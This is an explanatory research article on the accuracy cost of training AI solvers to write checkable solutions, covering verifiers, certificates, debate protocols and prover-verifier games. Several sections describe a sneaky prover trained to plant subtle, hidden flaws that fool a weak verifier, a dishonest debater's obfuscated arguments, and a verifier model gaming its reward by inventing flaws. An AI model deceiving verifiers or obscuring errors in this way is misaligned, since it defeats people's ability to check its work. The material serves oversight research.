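# The accuracy cost of training AI solvers to produce checkable solutions

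## What it means to check a solution, and how the cost is counted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve problems in mathematics, science and programming. A model used this way is a solver. It takes a problem and produces an answer, usually with a written solution that leads to it. Developers improve solvers by giving them problems and rewarding good attempts. They can reward any right answer, whatever text comes before it, or they can also require that the text let something weaker than the solver, such as a smaller model or a person in a hurry, tell a right solution from a wrong one.

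Rewarding only right answers is the simpler choice. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it a dominant method for the later stages of training, and point out that it does not require reasoning that weaker agents can follow. This matters after training, because a user with a new problem doesn't have the answer key that the developer had. Unless somebody or something can check the solution, the user can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

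A correct answer also does not show that the reasoning behind it is sound. A solver can reach it through flawed logic or a lucky error, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training that rewards only answers still produces usable reasoning. They trained a small open model on 40 kinds of task, deleted the answer from each piece of reasoning, and had a second model guess the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. If the two guesses agree, the reasoning is sufficient by itself. Training lowered that agreement on 17 of the 40 tasks. Usable reasoning therefore sometimes accompanies accuracy, but a developer cannot count on it.

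### Verifiers and what they have to get right

A verifier is whatever judges a solution. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024). Its main verifier was a language model with about a thousandth of the solver's compute. People were also hired to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), people rated every step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The strictest verifiers are programs such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language.

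A verifier can be a strong model, and its verdicts may still need checking. Shao and colleagues trained a large model to score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). This model could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score but listing flaws that did not exist, so they trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real.

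A solver's work is checkable by a given verifier if the verifier accepts correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones, including those written to deceive it (soundness). Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Deception makes soundness harder to meet, because a verifier that catches a solver's ordinary mistakes may still accept errors that a second model has learned to hide.

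Papers define completeness and soundness slightly differently. For completeness, Kirchner and colleagues require the solver to get every problem right and the verifier to accept every one of those solutions. For soundness, they only require the verifier to reject wrong solutions from models in the same family as the solver. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, require the verifier to accept solutions only when the answer is right, and to reject every wrong solution, whatever its source. They object that the older definition makes accuracy part of checkability, although a solver can fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to the rest. This is a good objection, because finding out how much accuracy a solver loses by writing checkable solutions requires measuring accuracy and checkability separately. Real models don't fully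 meet either definition, so experiments report how often the verifier accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones.

Legibility is the matching property for human readers, meaning how well people can judge whether a solution is correct by reading it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found that researchers use the word loosely. Some ask whether a weak model can catch bad solutions, while others ask whether a person can follow the text, often using a strong AI judge in place of the person. The paper added another measure, which is how often a weak model finishes a problem correctly after reading the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning. Such measures can disagree. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models in the study, repeated itself the least but ranked eleventh for usefulness to weak models. Concise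 reasoning may be pleasant to read but still skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

A checkable solution also does not have to record how the solver found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues leave that question to explainability research and ask only whether a reader can verify the solution as written.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Solvers write out their reasoning because doing so makes them more accurate. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, can improve the chain of thought without anyone grading it.

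*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known training recipe. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple rule scored each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code against tests. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward placed no condition on the reasoning except that it appear between set markers. The resulting text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language. In a trial on a smaller model, this left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Keeping to one language is a much weaker requirement than writing a checkable solution, but the trial is relevant here because it compared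 the same model with and without an extra requirement on its text.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison of the two on a language task. It distinguished wrong final answers from wrong steps in solutions that still end correctly. Grading only the final answer misses all errors of the second kind.

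Developers often use feedback to train a reward model, which scores solutions. They then use the reward model to pick the best of many attempts or to supply the reward while the solver trains. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) separates the form of the feedback from the form of the reward model, since a reward model that scores individual steps can be trained using only labels on final answers. The distinction between reward model and solver matters when measuring any loss of accuracy, because a result about reward models concerns how well they select among solutions, and the solver that wrote those solutions may not have changed.

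### From alignment tax to legibility tax

In AI safety, an alignment tax is the extra cost of building a system that behaves as people intend, compared with one that does not. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in a 2022 essay, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, where the more aligned model scores lower on some task than the unaligned one. Development taxes cover researchers' effort, computing and payment for human feedback. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months it takes to make a raw model aligned enough to release.

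Leike thought it more natural to express a performance tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs when it answers to get from Z′ back to Z. If it must always make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. How large a tax people will accept depends on the use. Leike guessed that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, while a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research. The tax can also be negative if the safer method performs better, as OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports for process supervision in mathematics.

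Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to written solutions and called the loss a legibility tax. In Leike's scheme it is a performance tax, and it comes out as a difference:

legibility tax = accuracy of the correctness-only solver − accuracy of the checkable solver

Both solvers must have the same training compute and face the same test problems. Otherwise the difference in their accuracy also reflects longer training or easier questions. The legibility tax excludes wages for people who rate steps and the work of building a verifier, which count as development taxes, so a method with a legibility tax of zero can still be expensive.

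Whether training for checkability appears to raise or lower accuracy depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that, on grade-school mathematics, the checkable solver made about half the accuracy gain of a solver trained only for correctness. The checkable solver was therefore more accurate than the model from which both started, but less accurate than the correctness-only solver. Only the comparison with the correctness-only solver measures the accuracy lost by requiring checkability, because the gain over the starting model includes everything that further training would have brought anyway.

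The measured accuracy loss depends partly on when the correctness-only solver's training stops. Kirchner and colleagues remark that they could have stopped it earlier, when the solver was less accurate and its solutions were easier to read, and that they know of no principled rule for when to stop. An earlier stop would have made the loss smaller.

Jiao and colleagues come close to making the comparison the formula requires. They trained two solvers from the same small model, with the same reward and the same update rule. While one of them trained, a frozen copy of the starting model took over at random between words, about half the time, so an attempt earned its reward only if the two reached the right answer together. Tested alone on competition mathematics, the two solvers performed on par, so any loss of accuracy was too small to measure. However, this method trains a solver to write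 reasoning that another model can continue, which is not quite the same as reasoning it can judge. Yu and colleagues also matched the accuracy of answer-only training after adding a reward for reasoning that is sufficient on its own.

Comparisons across unrelated models are much weaker evidence. Roytburg and colleagues found a mild negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning to weaker models. But the 12 models they compared come from several companies and differ in size and training, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of asking for checkable work.

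In theorem proving, as Shao and colleagues point out, a proof often doesn't end in a number that a rule could compare with an answer key. There is therefore no correctness-only solver in the plain sense, so the comparison needs another baseline, such as a solver that writes informal proofs (in ordinary mathematical language).

### What a user of the verifier receives

Accuracy counts every correct answer, but someone who relies on a verifier acts only on the solutions it accepts. The relevant measure for that user is the accepted-and-right rate, the share of all problems where the answer is correct and the verifier accepts the solution.

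In an invented example, two solvers face the same 1,000 problems. Solver A's developer rewarded only right answers, and A is right on 800 problems. A's verifier accepts 90% of its right solutions and 50% of its wrong ones. Solver B's developer also rewarded checkability. B is right on 600 problems, and B's verifier accepts 95% of its right solutions and 5% of its wrong ones.

| Invented example, 1,000 problems | Solver A | Solver B |
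|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 600 |
| Right and accepted | 720 | 570 |
| Wrong and accepted | 100 | 20 |
| Rejected | 180 | 410 |
| Accepted-and-right rate | 72% | 57% |

The legibility tax is 20 percentage points. B's user accepts 150 fewer right answers than A's user, a gap of 15 percentage points, but also 80 fewer errors. If an accepted right answer counts as 1 and an accepted error counts as −c, A is worth 720 − 100c and B is worth 570 − 20c. B is the better choice when 80c is more than 150, which means when one error does more harm than about 1.9 right answers do good. Somebody collecting ideas to try out might well prefer A, but an engineer calculating the load on a beam would prefer B.

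A's user cannot get the same protection just by accepting fewer solutions. Discarding four in five of A's accepted solutions at random would reduce the accepted errors to 20 but leave only 144 right answers, compared with B's 570. To do better, the user needs a verifier that is better at distinguishing A's right solutions from its wrong ones.

The two definitions of completeness also rank these solvers differently. Under Kim and Lee's definition, which covers only the problems a solver got right, B scores 95% and A scores 90%. Kirchner and colleagues also count a wrong answer as a failure of completeness, which puts A ahead, 72% to 57%.

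Rejected solutions also take work to handle, and B produces 230 more of them. If handling each one offsets a tenth of the value of a right answer, the break-even point moves from 1.9 to about 2.2. Declining to answer can still be worthwhile. Uesato and colleagues reduced their best final-answer error rate from 12.7% to 2.7% by letting the model abstain on 30% of the questions.

All of this takes the verifier's acceptance rates as given, and those rates describe the mistakes that B makes on its own. They are weak evidence of how often the verifier would accept wrong solutions that somebody has tuned to get past it. If the verifier accepted half of B's 400 wrong solutions instead of one in twenty, B's user would accept 200 errors, and B would be worse than A on both counts.

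## Why a checkable answer can be harder to produce than a correct one

Solver B in the invented example was 20 points less accurate than solver A, but the definition of a legibility tax doesn't require it to be positive. A demand for checkable work can lower but never raise the best accuracy a solver can reach. It also changes how close training comes to that best accuracy, and the change can be in either direction.

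### A smaller set of acceptable solvers

For a model of fixed size, each possible setting of its internal parameters is a different solver. If M is the highest accuracy among all these solvers, and M′ is the highest accuracy among those whose work the verifier can check, then M′ can equal M but can't exceed it, because the second group is part of the first. This holds for any verifier and any subject.

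Training rarely finds the best setting, though. It adjusts the parameters a little at a time, using a limited number of examples, and stops somewhere short of the ceiling. If training for correct answers alone falls short of M by g, and training for checkable solutions falls short of M′ by g′, then

legibility tax = (M − g) − (M′ − g′) = (M − M′) + (g′ − g)

The first bracket, M − M′, is never negative, but g′ − g can have either sign. Suppose the accuracy ceiling is 95% for answer-only training (M) and 93% for checkability training (M′). If answer-only training falls 15 points short of its ceiling, the solver is 80% accurate. If checkability training falls only 8 points short, the solver is 85% accurate. The tax is then −5 points, even though requiring checkability lowered the ceiling by 2 points.

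Training a solver to produce checkable solutions could raise or lower its accuracy. Feedback on the solution can show where an attempt went wrong, while a reward for the final answer provides only one bit of information per attempt. But a solver that must be both correct and checkable earns its reward less often, and reinforcement learning makes little progress when rewards are rare. The solver also has to use some of its limited capacity on the justification.

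So an experiment can find a negative tax even if requiring checkable solutions lowered the ceiling, because the answer-only solver may have had a lot left to learn. Better training brings both solvers closer to their ceilings, until only the difference between the ceilings remains. A negative tax measured on weak solvers could therefore vanish or become positive on strong ones.

### Certificates

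How far the ceiling falls depends largely on whether right answers have cheap justifications. Some do. A certificate is a short piece of extra text that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer without repeating the work. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and the certificate is an identity:

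53 = 212 − 159

The verifier first checks that 53 divides both numbers, using 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. It then checks the identity 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

Both checks are necessary. 106 passes the identity check, because 106 = 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it doesn't divide 159. 1 divides both inputs, but it fails the identity check, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. A wrong answer therefore has no certificate, so soundness is perfect.

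In general, the certificate for a greatest common divisor is a pair of whole numbers. The verifier multiplies each input by one of them, checks that the results add up to the claimed divisor, and does two divisions to check that it divides both inputs. The solver has the harder job of finding the pair, which it can do with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm that repeatedly divides one number by another and carries the remainder forward. A solver could guess that the greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, since two large random numbers have no common factor greater than 1 about 61% of the time. But it would be very unlikely to guess the certificate, which is −11 and 13 (−11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1).

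Every pair of positive whole numbers has such a certificate, so in principle every correct answer can be checked. The practical questions are whether a small model can learn to produce the certificates and how doing so affects its answers.

### Small transformers that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Each model had 6.3 million parameters. The baseline learned to output only the divisor, while the others learned to add the certificate after it.

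The simplest method, transcript learning, trains the model to reproduce, piece by piece, worked examples that the verifier accepts. Annotated transcript learning adds the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm to each example, just before the certificate. A simple program removes those steps before the verifier checks the result.

Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no worked examples. The model writes its own divisor and certificate, the verifier checks them, and only the accepted attempts change the model. The verifier would almost never accept an attempt from an untrained model, so this method starts with a model already trained by transcript learning.

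| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid certificate | Legibility tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (baseline) | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 1.0 point |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 0.9 points |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 1.2 points |

Training for checkable solutions lowered accuracy by about one percentage point each time. Certificates were much harder to learn than answers. After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right divisor without a valid certificate on 38.5% of the pairs. Adding the intermediate steps reduced that share to 2.6%. The model's size and the verifier were the same in both cases, so most of the missing certificates were due to the training rather than a limit on what the model could do. The models also certified some pairs that need more steps than the annotations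 contained, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

These figures are probably weak evidence about whether written work can help a solver get the answer. The model outputs the divisor before it writes any steps, so the steps can't serve as a chain of thought. A solver that writes the same steps before its answer might gain accuracy from them.

The verifier-feedback result is also less certain than the others. The table of results implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, but the paper's text gives a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure caption gives the starting point as 48%. The end points are similar, but the size of the gain is unclear. Verifier feedback also took four million further rounds of training, against 100,000 for transcript learning, so the two methods weren't compared at equal compute.

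The guarantee comes from the verifier, which people wrote by hand and proved sound, unlike the learned verifier that Kirchner and colleagues used. In this approach, each new task needs its own verifier and its own training run. Euclid's algorithm supplies the worked examples quickly, but for many tasks finding a certificate is slow. In such cases, Amit and colleagues suggest choosing a certificate first and then constructing a problem that fits it. They acknowledge that a model may then learn patterns in how the problems were constructed instead of a general skill.

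### Right answers without a cheap justification

For many questions, only one of the possible answers has a known short certificate. One example is whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. An assignment that makes the formula true certifies a yes, but justifying a no means ruling out every assignment, and with 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ of them. Researchers know of no short certificate that works for every formula that no assignment makes true.

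Programs called SAT solvers answer these questions, and many of them can log their deductions so that a separate program can check a "no". Logging doesn't change the answer, but it takes time and storage and can keep solvers from using some fast techniques. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about dividing the whole numbers into two groups. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the logged proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Solvers have often switched off Gaussian elimination, an efficient way to handle constraints on whether an odd or even number of variables are true, because its steps become very long in the standard log format. Newer formats have made some of the techniques that were hard to log usable again.

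A SAT solver works in steps that another program can follow, while a trained model may reach an answer through patterns it absorbed from data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers how much longer a human-checkable version of such a computation might be. If human judgement is a computation, and any computation can run on an ordinary computer with at most a polynomial slowdown, then a checkable version exists and is at most polynomially longer. A polynomial increase can still be large. If the checkable version takes the square of the original number of steps, a shortcut of a million steps becomes an argument of a trillion. The essay's example is a quick rule of thumb that a model has learned from its training data, where the full justification could be about as long as the data.

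### Obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 partly to avoid writing out such long arguments. Two AI systems defend opposite answers. They break their claims into smaller ones and follow the disagreement down a single branch until it reaches something a human judge can settle. The judge sees only a small part of the argument, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that the honest debater could always steer the debate towards the flaw in the dishonest one's case.

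Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. The honest debater argues that it has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factors by repeating the process with different values of X, but no efficient method for factoring such numbers is publicly known. The honest debater can therefore only object that there is a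 mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more about the physics arguments and give a general recipe for them. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the chances are independent, ten such subclaims in support of a wrong answer include at least one falsehood 99.9% of the time, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

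Honest arguments can look just like obfuscated false ones. Barnes and Christiano show honest cases with around 30 claims in a partly expanded tree, where the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in an individual claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%. A judge can't reject obfuscated falsehoods of this form without also rejecting correct answers. Debate can therefore reduce accuracy, because a solver rewarded for winning has little reason to give a correct answer that it can defend only with a long and fragile argument.

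The evidence comes from a small number of questions, and the write-up doesn't report how often the tactic succeeded. It also depends on the researchers' failure to find a distinguishing mark, which somebody else might find. Even without the experiments, though, they seem right that experts are often justified in being 90% confident without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

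### How much work the honest debater has to do

The 2018 debate proposal assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Researchers later studied what happens when the honest debater's computing power is limited.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a single step that it alleges is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. In the more realistic case where people's judgements vary, the number depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in those judgements.

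The result depends heavily on T, which counts the steps in a version of the computation that a person could check from start to finish. The honest debater has to write out all of these steps, so if a model's shortcut takes a million steps and the checkable version takes a trillion, the debater has to write out a trillion. For problems where the solver must first come up with a solution, the theorem also assumes that the solution is given and doesn't count the work of finding it. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because the honest debater never relies on a claim without writing out its support, but this is the work that debate was supposed to save.

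An answer that is easy for a judge to check may still take the solver a lot of work to produce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can settle a dispute about a circuit of about a million logic gates by reading 23 bits. To make that possible, one debater writes down the value of every gate. The paper allows both debaters unlimited computing power and doesn't count their effort.

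In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the efficiency of following a single branch. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim. The prover is rewarded when it is right about the direction of an error.

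This removes most of the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 points and the prover gains little. If the prover repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

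The guarantee against wrong answers holds even when the prover's subclaims are too hard for either side to settle, but it requires a capable estimator. The paper proves that a good enough one exists with effort "comparable" to the prover's, but the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so "comparable" is accurate only when q is very small. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open empirical question.

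The guarantee for right answers needs two more assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some reasonably small number ρ. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and ρ is 4 if two-thirds of them do. In a proof that needs all of its q steps, the chances of error can add up, so ρ equals q.

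In training, the number of debates needed before the reward carries a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. Over five levels, the drug argument needs on the order of 1,000 debates. A proof with ten necessary steps at each level needs on the order of 100,000, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random. If a right answer has only unstable arguments in its favour, the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. Stability is also hard to define correctly. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition that had undermined the main theorem of an earlier version.

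A similar condition applies when a single untrusted prover replaces the debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study this setting in *How to Avoid Debate*, objecting that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. They cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that relies on outside judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. But if the result would still hold with a small share of wrong judgements, the verifier can spot-check them. For a share of 1%, the verifier needs on the order of 100 checks, however many judgements the computation uses.

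Chen and colleagues think redundancy could make many tasks more tolerant of individual errors, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This is harder for a long deduction, because one false step can invalidate the conclusion no matter how many other steps are right. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, but the solver still has to write every step.

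## Training a solver against a weak verifier

Amit and colleagues could write a verifier for greatest common divisors by hand because they knew what a valid certificate looks like. Nobody knows how to write such a program for solutions in ordinary English. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier is also a model. It learns which solutions to accept while the solver, called the prover, learns to write solutions the verifier will accept. Two models learning together can settle on signals that don't show whether a solution is correct, so much of the theory is about rules that prevent this.

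### The yes-or-no game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier sees the question and one message from a more powerful prover, then gives a probability that the answer is yes. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the right answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the right answer is. The two losses are therefore identical when the right answer is yes, but when it is no, lowering one raises the other.

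In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but it could look at only part of the image. During training, the prover learned to use its messages as coordinates. If the image contained such a plus, the prover pointed to it. If not, it pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

Anil and colleagues tested the finished verifier by freezing it and continuing to train the prover against it. They also searched directly for messages that would make it answer "yes". The verifier still rejected at least 99% of the images where the right answer was no. A second verifier, trained with a prover whose objective was always the right answer, rejected none of them under the same attacks. (These figures are labelled precision in the table and specificity in the caption, but only specificity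 fits the other numbers.) These results are the best of four training runs, so they are better evidence that the game can work than that it usually does.

### Why the verifier should move first

Each player in this game moves by choosing a whole strategy, which in practice means a network's weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play, which differ in who chooses first and when the players learn the question.

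| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier learns the question before it chooses (four orders) | It picks "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, and never learns to check |
| Prover, then verifier, then question | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Both at once, then question | The players can find a good protocol, or get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover |
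| Verifier first, with the question revealed later (two orders) | The players reach a complete and sound protocol |

A small example shows why a prover that moves first sends nothing useful. The right answer is yes half the time. The prover commits either to honest messages or to always sending the same blank one. It cannot send the honest "yes" message when the answer is no, just as nobody can write a valid certificate for a false claim. The prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the prover is honest, the verifier gives yes a probability of 0 whenever the answer is no, so the loss is infinite. If the messages are blank, the verifier can do no better than 50%, and the loss is 1. The average probability of yes is one half either way, but the logarithm penalizes a certain no far more than a coin flip, so the prover chooses blank messages.

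A verifier that moves first can commit to outputting "yes" only when it receives the honest "yes" message. The prover's best reply is to send that message whenever it can. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its strategy knowing that the follower will give its best reply. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads and doesn't yet know the question, these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The proof assumes that at least one available verifier strategy is complete and sound.

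Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that this match holds when the prover's message is a fixed function of the question and the verifier mixes fixed rules. But they constructed a problem where relaxing these restrictions means that an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

Hammond and Adam-Day also object to judging a verifier by its average loss. A verifier that can be fooled on one question in a million has a nearly perfect average, but an adversary may choose that question. They restored the match between equilibria and valid proofs with a game that penalises the worst case and lets the players exchange several messages. But training for the worst case is difficult because a developer has only a sample of the possible questions.

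### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the single-message game to mathematics problems with many possible answers. Their verifier judges a proposed solution instead of answering the question. Rewarding the prover only for acceptance would give it no incentive to be correct, so they gave it two roles. Both should write convincing solutions, but the helpful prover, h, should write correct ones and the sneaky prover, s, incorrect ones.

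For a problem x and a solution z, let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. In these symbols, their two conditions for a prover π from a family of models H to be checkable are:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

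Kirchner and colleagues restrict soundness to H because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, design and training. Both conditions depend only on the final answer, so if two errors cancel and the answer is still right, the solution counts as correct and the verifier is supposed to accept it.

The utilities of the verifier and the prover are averages (E) over problems:

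R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The loss l is zero only when the score equals the correctness, so the verifier does best by scoring correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. The prover's reward r depends on the score and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. The helpful prover's role is to produce correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to produce incorrect ones. Any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must increase with the score.

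By Theorem 1, if H contains every fixed assignment of solutions to problems, the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

One direction of the proof starts with a complete and sound pair. The helpful prover earns the highest reward, since all its solutions are right and score 1. The sneaky prover gets a score of 0 for any wrong solution and would earn even less for a right one. The verifier makes no mistakes, so none of the three gains by changing strategy.

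The other direction starts with an equilibrium. The verifier's loss must be zero, because the verifier moves first and could have chosen a strategy that makes no mistakes. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could switch to a correct solution and earn a higher reward. Since the verifier's loss is zero, it gives all these solutions a score of 1. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would use one, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero. So every incorrect solution must score 0, which makes the verifier sound even against incorrect solutions that neither prover wrote.

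The verifier can reject a correct solution that is confusing, as long as it accepts at least one correct solution to each problem. The helpful prover will then write a solution the verifier accepts, which is how the game can push a prover towards clear writing.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that a verifier with zero loss exists. Kim and Lee state this assumption explicitly in the proof for their version of the game, where they invoke a perfect classifier. A small language model is far from perfect, but the argument still holds if each problem has at least one correct solution that a verifier of the given size can distinguish from all the wrong ones. The theorem does not apply when a correct answer has no justification that the verifier can follow.

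The theorem also assumes that the helpful prover can produce any solution, including a correct one for every problem. Its accuracy at equilibrium is therefore 100%, and there is no legibility tax. A real prover has limited ability and may have to give up some accuracy to be convincing, so we can't use the theorem to estimate that loss.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between the theory and their experiment. Language models can't represent every assignment of solutions to problems, and they write different solutions on different attempts. Training neural networks also isn't guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. They therefore require only that the helpful prover usually write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and that the verifier withstand a limited set of attacks.

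### One round of training

The experiment used a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, extended with 100,000 examples that ChatGPT generated. Kirchner and colleagues split the problems at random into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had some light training on mathematical text, including proofs written by people. Each round then has four steps:

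1. Collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In the first round they all come from the initial prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of them. Each prover contributes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. Train the small verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. Freeze the verifier and train the large prover against it by reinforcement learning, on the other half of the problems.
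4. Keep the prover's solutions for the next verifier, return both models to their initial weights and start again.

In practice, the verifier's score V can be any number, and training compares pairs of solutions to the same problem. For a right and a wrong solution, the loss is −ln σ(V_right − V_wrong), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is about 0.31 if the right solution scores 1 point higher than the wrong one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Pairs with two right or two wrong solutions don't teach the verifier to tell right from wrong, which is a reason to train on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. A small penalty on V² keeps the scores centred near zero.

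A single large model plays both provers. For each attempt, it receives the instructions for one of the two roles, chosen at random. In both roles, it is told to explain every step in detail. The sneaky prover is also told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point the flaw out. Its instructions warn of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Training includes a small penalty for drifting too far from the model's initial weights.

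In the main experiment, a round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Some other experiments use a fixed number of steps. According to OpenAI, the whole procedure ends once the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier.

Because the weights are reset, the final prover doesn't build on the skills of earlier provers. It trains for one round against a verifier that has seen more kinds of mistakes. If later provers are better, the cause must be the new verifier or a longer round. A later round can be longer because the sneaky prover may need more steps to catch up.

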